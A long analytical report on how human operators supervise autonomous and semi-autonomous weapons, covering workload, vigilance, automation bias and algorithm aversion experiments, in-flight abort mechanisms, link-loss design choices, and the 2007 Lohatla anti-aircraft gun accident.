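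Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the idea of human control assumes too much micromanagement, and that people should instead command autonomous machines by setting intent and constraints. This fits what OFFSET's operators did. But this style of command depends on trust and a shared understanding of the mission, and they judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

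### When the number changes

Most experiments keep the number of machines fixed, but a real group of munitions shrinks as they attack or crash and grows when a second unit launches more. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours flew across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to report its colour and rate how demanding the task had been.

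When the number of drones changed by two between clips, accuracy showed no clear pattern. But participants tended to rate a given number of drones as more demanding if the previous clip had shown two more, as though the earlier effort had not worn off. When the number changed by eight or more, this effect on ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

An operator may therefore perform worst just after a second launch doubles the number of munitions on the screen. Commanders could give an operator new munitions to supervise a few at a time, if the enemy allows it. Hunt and colleagues recruited members of the public online. They say that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, and that no single number of drones can serve as a general limit, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

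Software can sometimes warn that an operator is about to miss something. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that used fan-out and a record of where the operator was looking to predict when a drone would fly into a hazard unnoticed. When the system alerted operators at those moments, damage to the drones fell by half. These warnings relied on the software having the hazards' locations, so it could not give the same warning about a civilian lorry it had misclassified as a tank.

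### Long watches

An air defence crew may watch a screen for months without needing to stop an engagement. Cummings and colleagues note that military operations often consist of long periods of inactivity broken by short bursts of intense work. People can perform badly in both conditions, because of boredom or overload.

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss some. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

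One main explanation is that sustained watching is hard work and uses up attention, which suggests shorter watches and more breaks. The other is that monotony lets the mind wander, which suggests giving the operator more to do. Researchers also disagree about how far laboratory results apply to real duty, where the display is more varied and the stakes are higher. But an operator waiting for a rare error on a mostly quiet screen is in much the same position as Mackworth's subjects.

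Shorter watches need more crews, and after each handover the new operator spends a few minutes learning what the tracks are. Cummings and colleagues mention the alternative of switching the automation off for a set period each hour so that the operator has to do the work. This would suit a battery in a quiet sector better than one expecting a salvo. Trainers could also insert artificial tracks into the display to keep the crew alert. On a live weapon, that would require a very dependable way to prevent anyone from firing at an artificial track and to stop crews from dismissing a real one as a test.

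### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because people do it less reliably than a machine, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer does the task every day, so their skill fades and they know less about the current situation. The cases they have to take over are also likely to be the hardest, since the machine handles the easy ones. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator might have minutes to diagnose a fault.

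A more reliable weapon gives its crew less practice at spotting mistakes. Suppose an air defence system misidentifies one in every thousand tracks it engages. A crew that sees 50 engagements has a 95% chance of seeing no mistakes, which would leave it with no experience of what one looks like. With an error rate of one in ten, the same crew would see about five mistakes and would learn to check. The more reliable system is still much safer overall, but its crew adds less protection than their presence suggests.

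Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find the same pattern among people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, and they do less of the work that would keep their judgment sharp. Some of this evidence comes from users' own accounts, and a programmer usually has more time than an air defence operator, so the findings are better evidence of how oversight weakens than of how much it weakens.

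Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. For a weapon, this means regular simulator sessions in which the system makes convincing mistakes, and practice at running the engagement by hand. Armed forces that adopt autonomous weapons to save on crews and training may be reluctant to pay for these sessions. Practice could help the supervisor of a slow loitering munition spot a bad target within a minute, but even an expert facing a missile at 900 m/s has less than seven seconds to respond.

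## How operators judge what the machine tells them

Even with a clear display and enough time, an operator can trust the machine too much or too little. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong identification, an error typical of automation bias, while the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data, which is typical of algorithm aversion. A remedy for one error can make the other worse. Experiments on military tasks give only mixed support to the assumption, common among legal and ethical writers, that automation bias is the main danger. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

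### Who follows a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each. They then identified ten more in pictures that hid some features, with a limit of 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

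On average, participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds. With only two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person in about half of all rounds, so participants followed the advice in up to 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores. It rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for people with the highest. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot know when to check.

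The curve alone does not establish this, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Changing a wrong answer after correct advice is good judgment, not bias. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index whose highest recorded score was 0.86.

Better evidence comes from people who had identified fewer than three of the five practice aircraft correctly. When those with little AI background changed an answer, they were right to do so only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people choose which advice to take, though the result again depends on the small number of people with high scores for AI background.

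Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Participants were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst. But when the researchers said that testing and training were incomplete, participants followed the algorithm more often than the human, so they had no general preference for people over machines.

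*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 civilians from the nine-country experiment. The civilians did the task in 2022, and the cadets did the same task in May 2025. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets' age and education. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

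The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The researchers ran a statistical model on the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. It predicted that cadets would follow the advice in 8.3% of those trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap. The reported rates of algorithm aversion were almost the same, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

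Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The number of trials in their analysis is a reason to doubt this conclusion.

### What the percentages count

The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the civilians should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, and the cadets about 524. The AI should have contradicted the participant in only about half of these. But the paper reports 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets, close to the full number, so the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant.

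The table shows what each percentage seems to measure. The last row is an estimate that assumes half the trials had correct advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Share of which trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Reported "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
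| The same "averse" responses | About 89% | About 90% | Easier trials with correct AI advice |

The figures in the last row are implausibly high. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so their first answers should have matched most of the correct advice, leaving them nothing to change. If the researchers counted everyone who kept their answer as averse to the advice, they included participants who already agreed with it, which would explain the high figures.

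If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, about 200 of the 229 "averse" responses would have come from cadets who already agreed with the AI, and only about 30 from cadets who rejected correct advice. The same calculation for the civilians, who identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, leaves about 300 real rejections out of 718. These estimates are rough because the practice pictures were clearer and had no time limit. But they show that the reported 45% does not measure aversion, and that the two groups could differ in aversion despite their similar rates.

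The results for bias are more reliable. The adjusted figures are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they exclude trials with correct advice. They probably still understate how often people abandon a right answer when a machine contradicts it, since they seem to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The cadets were probably right more often at first, which gave them more chances to be misled, so their advantage over the civilians may be larger than measured.

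The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its tables show 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference.

### When it makes sense to follow the machine

How much anyone should rely on a machine depends on how accurate both of them are. Suppose a person identifies aircraft correctly with probability *p*, a machine does so with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the machine is:

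*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

| Person's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 90% | 89% |
| 77% | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 90% | 32% |
| 77% | 50% | 23% |

The first row uses the civilians' practice score, which is barely better than guessing. Someone with that score has good reason to follow a well-tested machine, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The last row is closer to the cadets' position in the experiment, where the advice was right only about half the time. Their best policy was to ignore it, but nobody had told them so, and they received no feedback after the practice rounds.

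The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when its testing was described as incomplete. The civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' results show that they paid attention to information about testing. Kahn and colleagues also see them as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but they cannot show that this trust matched the adviser's accuracy, because the "well-tested" advice was wrong as often as the other kind.

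In real operations, the person and the machine often share sources of error. If fog or a faulty sensor misleads both, they will make the same mistake, and no disagreement will alert anyone to it. An operator who looks only at the symbol on the display has no independent opinion, so their agreement is not additional evidence that the machine is right.

### When a strike may kill civilians

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied military targeting, where the stakes are much higher than in identifying an aircraft in a picture. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. The researchers planned to have participants assess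 intelligence about a target that came either from AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when they expected heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

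This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to targeting software, because the participants were military personnel and the interface resembled a system in use. But the comparison with human analysts does not measure how carefully participants checked the targets. Suppose they approved 90% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 80% of those recommended by software. The difference would look like algorithm aversion even if they should have refused many of the strikes they approved in both groups.

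It is also unclear whether participants' greater reluctance to follow the AI was algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which would make it a mistake. If the intelligence was weak, those who doubted it were right, and in a real operation their doubts might have saved civilian lives. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how much more reluctant they were. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

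*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists several causes of people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. People may want to make their own decisions, object morally to leaving a judgment to an algorithm, or believe that human experts have knowledge an algorithm lacks. They may not understand why algorithms perform well, and they tend to forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. Some of these motives are probably stronger when civilians may die. For example, an officer who will have to justify a strike may prefer information from an analyst they can question.

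### Why the results differ

In an experiment for the Australian Army, AI labels had no significant effect on whether participants decided to shoot in fairly simple simulated battlefield scenes, where they trusted their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how "vision AI" labelled what was on the screen in some scenes, for example as a person or a vehicle. The researchers used choice modelling, which estimates how features of a scene affect people's decisions, and gave participants a questionnaire afterwards.

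The researchers conclude that some fears about vision AI are premature and some hopes may be unfounded. In a related article, the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may sometimes ignore AI output. But a label such as "person" adds little to what a participant can already see, and it does not indicate whether that person is a civilian. An air defence crew cannot see its targets directly, so the Australian result is weak evidence that such a crew would ignore a wrong identification.

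Participants in the nine-country experiment also changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft, allowed less time and always came last, so the experiment cannot show which of these made people rely more on advice.

Mary Cummings argued in a 2004 paper that time pressure can worsen automation bias. Once a computer has proposed a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it. Missile retargeting gives them many opportunities to make this mistake. When software recommends a missile for an urgent new target, checking whether another missile would be better takes much longer than accepting the recommendation. The participants who kept answering text messages in her experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles would probably have neglected such checks too.

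Operators' trust also depends on the machine's record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Armed forces want their weapons to be consistently accurate, so crews may be more prone to bias than study participants who receive random advice. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after it had failed, even if it was normally reliable. A crew could therefore trust a system too much after a year without failures and too little after a well-publicised accident.

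Expertise can make people rely less on algorithms without improving their decisions. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* describes experiments from 2019 in which people generally gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A low rate of automation bias in a military group might likewise come from a general reluctance to take advice, which would protect the group from some of the machine's errors but also lead it to discount correct advice.

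The experiments also made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Kahn and colleagues tested whether people would abandon their own answer, the Israeli study compared AI with human analysts, and the Australian one compared decisions with and without AI. The same officer might readily change their mind after AI advice, still prefer advice from a human, and ignore both when they can see the target clearly.

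### Does training help?

The cadet experiment compared two existing groups, only one of which had been through West Point, and did not train anyone. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents it as evidence that training works.

The groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets were all students at one selective American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were mostly men, had better practice scores and received a little course credit for taking part. They also took the survey three years later, when AI chatbots had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because the task requires no technical knowledge and the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, but they accept that newer AI tools account for some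 of the cadets' higher scores for AI background.

The statistical model adjusted for some of these differences, and the gap between the groups remained. But neither people's AI background nor their practice scores predicted whether they would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for their group. This makes it harder to attribute the cadets' results to their knowledge of AI. Other possible causes are military training in making decisions under pressure and the kind of student West Point admits.

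Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers want to repeat the experiment with enlisted leaders and more experienced officers. A stronger test would assign some air defence crews to the training at random and compare their errors with those of other crews. It would need to include both correct and incorrect advice, because training that simply made crews suspicious would reduce automation bias but could also lead them to dismiss warnings of real missiles.

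### Explanations and deliberate friction

In the Israeli study, explanations reduced participants' aversion to AI and, according to the abstract, led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. This fits the experiments with uninhabited vehicles, where more detailed displays helped students accept correct advice but did little to help them reject wrong advice. Explanations therefore seem more useful against aversion than against bias. They may help a crew that wrongly distrusts a good system, but could make a crew that already trusts a faulty system more confident in its mistakes.

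The effect also depends on the user. In a controlled study, National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when AI gave them more explainable recommendations. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the presentation changed each time. How a system presents its advice can therefore affect whether people accept it, regardless of the advice's quality.

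Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A prompt to check whether any friendly aircraft was due back on a track's route might be more useful to a Patriot crew than a list of the criteria the track had met.

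Designers can also add steps that slow an operator's acceptance of the machine's output. An operator might have to record their own identification of a target before seeing the computer's, wait a few seconds, or check a second source. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Designs that made them answer first, wait for the advice or ask to see it reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Weapon operators might also resist the extra steps, treating them as a formality or looking for ways around them.

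In both aircraft identification experiments, all participants answered before seeing any advice. This gave them a chance to form their own opinion, so bias might be higher among operators who see the computer's identification first. The experiments cannot show how much difference the order made, because no group saw the advice first.

Friction also takes time, which makes it unsuitable for some weapons. An operator with 40 seconds to judge a missile track could spend ten checking the flight schedule, but one with seven seconds could not. Friction can protect people only if the weapon holds fire until the operator responds. If a battery in automatic mode prompts its operator to confirm a track but fires anyway when the time runs out, the extra step only uses up time in which the operator could have vetoed the engagement. A loitering munition may be able to circle until the operator responds,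 but a battery facing a fast missile may be hit if it waits.

### Judging advice and supervising a weapon

Participants in the cadet experiment had to change their answer to follow wrong advice, so those who did nothing could not show automation bias as the researchers measured it. With an operator-supervised weapon, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, so the same reluctance to change course that protected participants could stop an operator from vetoing a wrong engagement. The figures of 8.3% and 18.2% are therefore weak evidence of how often a supervisor would fail to use a veto.

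The experiment could not measure omission errors either, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their first answer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied such errors in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was highly reliable but not perfect. They missed events when the computer did not alert them, and monitored the instruments less well than participants without a computer. They also followed wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted the computer. Their task did not involve weapons, but it was much closer to a weapon supervisor's job than answering a series of questions, because they had to watch a usually reliable system for the rare event it missed.

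The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and required an answer for each decision. A weapon's operator might have to stay alert through months of quiet watches, and may also be in danger. In the Israeli study, expected civilian harm made participants more reluctant to approve an AI-recommended strike. An air defence crew has to weigh the risk of killing a friendly pilot against the risk that holding fire will get the crew killed. Experiments on approving strikes cannot show which fear would influence the crew more.

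Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting errors might look like automation bias, but a decision by senior officers would have caused them. Training operators to be more sceptical would then do little good unless the procedures changed too.

Similar problems arise with targeting software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, discusses reports that people checked targets for less than a minute. It attributes these hurried checks to a probable mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. A commentary from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that permissive Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. Neither commentary bases its explanation on an experiment. Researchers could test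 the effect of pressure by giving some crews a quota or a superior who demands quick approvals, and comparing how many wrong recommendations they and other crews accept. Kahn and colleagues suggest using team experiments to study how standard procedures affect reliance on AI.

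## Stopping an engagement or a weapon in flight

An operator who has noticed a wrong attack and decided to stop it still needs a control that works in time. Some controls act on a launcher beside the crew, some send a radio command to a weapon many kilometres away, and others rely on a timer or sensor inside the weapon.

### Seven ways to stop

| Method | Signal needed | Latest it can work | Fielded example |
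|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding consent | None, because the weapon waits for approval | Until the operator approves | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Veto | A command to the launcher, usually by cable | Until the missile leaves | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Ceasing fire | A command to the gun or battery | Between shots | Phalanx |
| Diverting or aborting in flight | A radio or satellite command to the weapon | Until the weapon can no longer turn away | Tomahawk Block IV, Harop |
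| Self-destruction | A radio command or a trigger on board | Until the weapon is so close that its fragments would hit the target | Patriot missiles |
| Automatic expiry | None, because a clock on board runs out | At the preset time | American scatterable mines, which destroy themselves after 4 hours to 15 days |
| Cutting power | A switch or a broken circuit | Until the next shot | Guns on powered mounts |

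Withholding consent is the most dependable method because it still works if the data link fails or the operator falls asleep. Methods that rely on a command can fail if it arrives late or not at all. Expiry needs no command, but it occurs regardless of what is happening around the target.

American air defence crews have separate orders for different kinds of stop. After "cease fire", a crew stops shooting at a track but keeps following it, and lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if possible, destroy missiles already in flight. An officer who orders "cease fire" to save a friendly jet may therefore leave a missile flying towards it. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, an American standard for air defence displays, has a different mark for each order and a third for an automatic engagement on hold. Radio language is less specific. In *Multiservice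 Brevity Codes*, "abort" is a call to cease any action, attack, event or mission, so it can also mean a veto.

A gun stops quickly on command, but a rapid-fire gun can shoot many rounds before the operator reacts. The current Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second. The land version uses shells that self-destruct after a few seconds, which limits the damage from those that miss.

### Harop and Harpy

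Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two loitering munitions with similar airframes but advertises an abort function for only one. According to the brochure *HAROP* (2025), the Harop can fly for nine hours, and a remote operator supervises its attack and can abort it. *HARPY* (2025) describes the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and lists no abort function.

The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, explains how the company's loitering munitions attack. A Harop flies itself to its search area while an operator in a ground shelter checks on it periodically. An operator with several Harops directs one at a time through the search and attack while monitoring the others. The operator picks a target on the video and orders the dive. If the target stops meeting the conditions for attack, the operator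 can break off and reuse the munition.

The Harpy attacks radars by itself and breaks off automatically if its target stops transmitting. The enemy's radar crew can therefore stop a Harpy by switching off their equipment, while the crew that launched it apparently can't stop it. The military case for this design is that a silent radar cannot guide missiles, so the Harpy achieves part of its purpose even without hitting anything. It also needs no data link, which an enemy could jam. But it will not break off if civilians are near a radar that is still transmitting.

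The Harop is closer to the industry norm. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as having operator approval, a two-way link and the ability to abort. They caution that manufacturers may exaggerate or play down autonomy depending on the audience, and that public sources do not show how forces actually use these weapons. It is unclear, for example, whether anyone has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

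An advertised abort also works only while the operator has a link to the munition. The Aviationist gives the Harop's link a range of about 200 km. At that distance, the earth's curve blocks the signal from a ground antenna 10 metres high unless the munition is above roughly 2,100 metres. If the munition dived straight down at 100 metres per second, the operator would lose contact about 20 seconds before impact. A relay aircraft or a satellite would keep the link open, and FlightGlobal describes a Harop with a satellite link. Versions may differ in other ways too. Airforce Technology says the Harop can also home in on radars, which IAI's brochure does not mention, so buyers need to check which controls their version has.

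IAI's Mini Harpy combines both kinds of seeker, and the company offers it with either operator control or full autonomy. According to The Aviationist, the operator can abort an attack in either mode, and the munition then climbs back to its waiting orbit. Janes quotes IAI's claim that operators have control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". This cannot be literally true, because any munition needs some distance to turn away.

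### Cruise missiles

A Tomahawk cruise missile flying at about 880 km/h takes nearly 70 minutes to cover 1,000 km, and the situation at the target can change in that time. The Block IV version can circle while its controllers decide whether to send it a new target, but its remaining fuel limits which targets it can reach. A missile with a range of 1,600 km that has already flown 1,000 km can reach only targets within 600 km, or less if it has been circling.

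The missile remains dangerous after operators call off the original attack, because it cannot land. Planners therefore need to choose an alternative target or a crash site before launch.

Operators cannot send commands to the Anglo-French Storm Shadow missile after launch. Near the end of its flight, the missile compares the view from its infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. If the two don't match and planners have judged the risk to civilians high, it can fly on to a crash point they have chosen. This check could stop an attack on the wrong building, but not one on the intended target after civilians had moved in.

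### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which a stop command can still change the outcome. For a bullet, it is when the bullet leaves the barrel. For a diving munition, it depends on how quickly the command arrives and how sharply the munition can turn. The distance it needs to pull out of a vertical dive is roughly:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ turning acceleration

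Suppose the command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the munition can turn at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. At 50 metres per second, the munition needs about 100 metres to receive the command and turn away, so the operator has to send it at least two seconds before impact. At 100 metres per second, it needs about 360 metres, or 3.6 seconds. A faster dive therefore moves the last point at which the operator can abort much farther from the target, where the operator's picture is less detailed. The operator's reaction time adds to these distances and times.

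Steering a munition away from its target can take less distance than saving the munition. At 100 metres per second, the same munition could shift its impact point 50 metres to one side if the operator sent the command about two seconds before impact. This helps only if there is an empty place for it to hit, and by then the operator has no time to look for one. Disarming the warhead could work even later, but more than 100 kg of airframe would still strike the target at high speed.

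The operator of a Harop at the edge of its radio range would lose the ability to stop it much earlier, because radio contact would end about 20 seconds before impact. In that case, a better antenna position or a relay would help more than a more agile munition.

### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a study of civilian robots, a robot that fails enters a safe mode or alerts a person. A warehouse robot can stop moving, but a munition with a live warhead and limited fuel has no equally safe option.

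The military case for continuing the attack is strongest when jamming is heavy, because otherwise an enemy could defeat the weapon just by breaking its link. Continuing is also easier to justify if the operator approved a fixed military target a few seconds earlier. That approval becomes weaker the longer the weapon flies without contact. If the operator had not yet chosen a target, continuing would mean letting the weapon select one itself, which the 2012 edition of the American directive prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

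A weapon that returns can be used on another mission, but only if it can land. IAI left landing gear and parachutes off the Harop and Harpy because they would have added weight, cost and complexity. Its much smaller Rotem, a four-rotor munition that one soldier can carry, can fly back to its operator and has a mechanism to make recovery safe. However, an enemy might follow a returning munition to find the crew, and the munition could miss its landing place if satellite navigation is jammed.

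Loitering gives the link a chance to recover and keeps the weapon available. It works best if the munition first flies back to where it last had a good signal, since circling near the jammer would use up fuel without restoring the link. Loitering also gives the enemy time, and the munition still needs a rule for what to do when its fuel runs low.

Self-destruction prevents an unsupervised attack and stops the enemy from capturing and studying the weapon. Israel's air-launched Delilah, which cannot land, destroys itself when its operator aborts the mission. But if munitions self-destruct when they lose their link, one cheap jammer could destroy a whole group of them.

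A weapon can follow different rules at different stages. It might loiter if it loses contact before the operator has chosen a target, continue if it loses contact in the last few seconds of an approved attack, and destroy itself over empty ground when its fuel runs low. The operator needs to memorize these rules because the display cannot show which one the weapon is following after it loses contact.

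### How an enemy can trigger or block a stop

Jamming a signal is usually much easier than forging one. If a munition attacks unless it receives a stop command, an enemy can block the command and leave the operator unable to prevent a mistake. If the munition instead needs repeated permission to continue, jamming stops the attack. Designers can choose between these failures, but they can't eliminate both while the weapon depends on a radio link.

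An enemy could also forge commands. To prevent this, each command can carry an encrypted code that proves who sent it and a serial number that stops an enemy from recording a genuine command and replaying it. These protections can also block a genuine stop command if the crew has the wrong codes. Problems with codes do occur in war. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked codes for one of its identification signals. If each munition has its own code, one stolen code can't be used to stop them all, but stopping thirty munitions at once becomes more complicated.

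### The chance that an abort succeeds

For an abort to succeed, the operator has to notice the error, judge it correctly, have a working link and act in time. Suppose the chances are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 30%, even though every step is more likely to succeed than to fail. The table shows how the overall chance changes when one of the four improves and the other three stay the same.

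| Step | Chance at present | Overall success if it rises by 0.1 | Overall success if it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | 0.8 | 34% | 38% |
| Judging it correctly | 0.7 | 35% | 43% |
| Having a link | 0.6 | 35% | 50% |
| Acting in time | 0.9 | 34% | 34% |

Improving the link helps most because it is the weakest step, but a small improvement there helps only slightly more than the same improvement to another step. A force might get better value from training if that costs less than a more reliable link. Even a perfect link would leave half of the wrong attacks unstopped. Stopping 90% of them would require each of the four steps to succeed about 97% of the time.

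A camera that shows the target clearly from farther away could help the operator notice an error, judge it and act before the point of no return. These steps can also become harder together, for instance when jamming degrades the video before it breaks the link.

Changing what the munition does when it loses its link can have a much larger effect. If it breaks off whenever the link fails, and the link fails in 40% of both correct and wrong attacks, the chance of stopping a wrong attack becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 70%. If 5 attacks in 100 are wrong, the new rule stops about two more of them, on average, but also interrupts 38 correct ones. That may be acceptable for a munition that can circle and try again, especially near civilians. A commander whose troops are under fire from the target would probably not accept it.

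### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during training at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The official investigations found a mechanical fault, but some early reports blamed a computer, and people still cite the accident as an example of a robot weapon out of control.

Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave the first official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and were firing at ground targets. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrels, rather than electric mode, in which the barrels move within computerised limits. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung to the left and one barrel fired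 along the row.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a military board of inquiry had found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to Lekota the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the military and police investigations ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

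Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were missing. He said these would have kept the gun within its permitted arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The broken connection explains why the gun could swing, but not why nothing limited the swing. The defence force kept the full report confidential, so the public could not check how the board dealt with this question. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* records that an opposition politician was still asking for the report under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu.

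The length of the burst is also uncertain. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament it took one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this gun normally fires about nine rounds a second, so 15 to 20 shots from one barrel would take around two seconds. An early newspaper story, repeated in the Mail & Guardian, described hundreds of shells and an officer who tried to stop the gun, but the official count is far lower.

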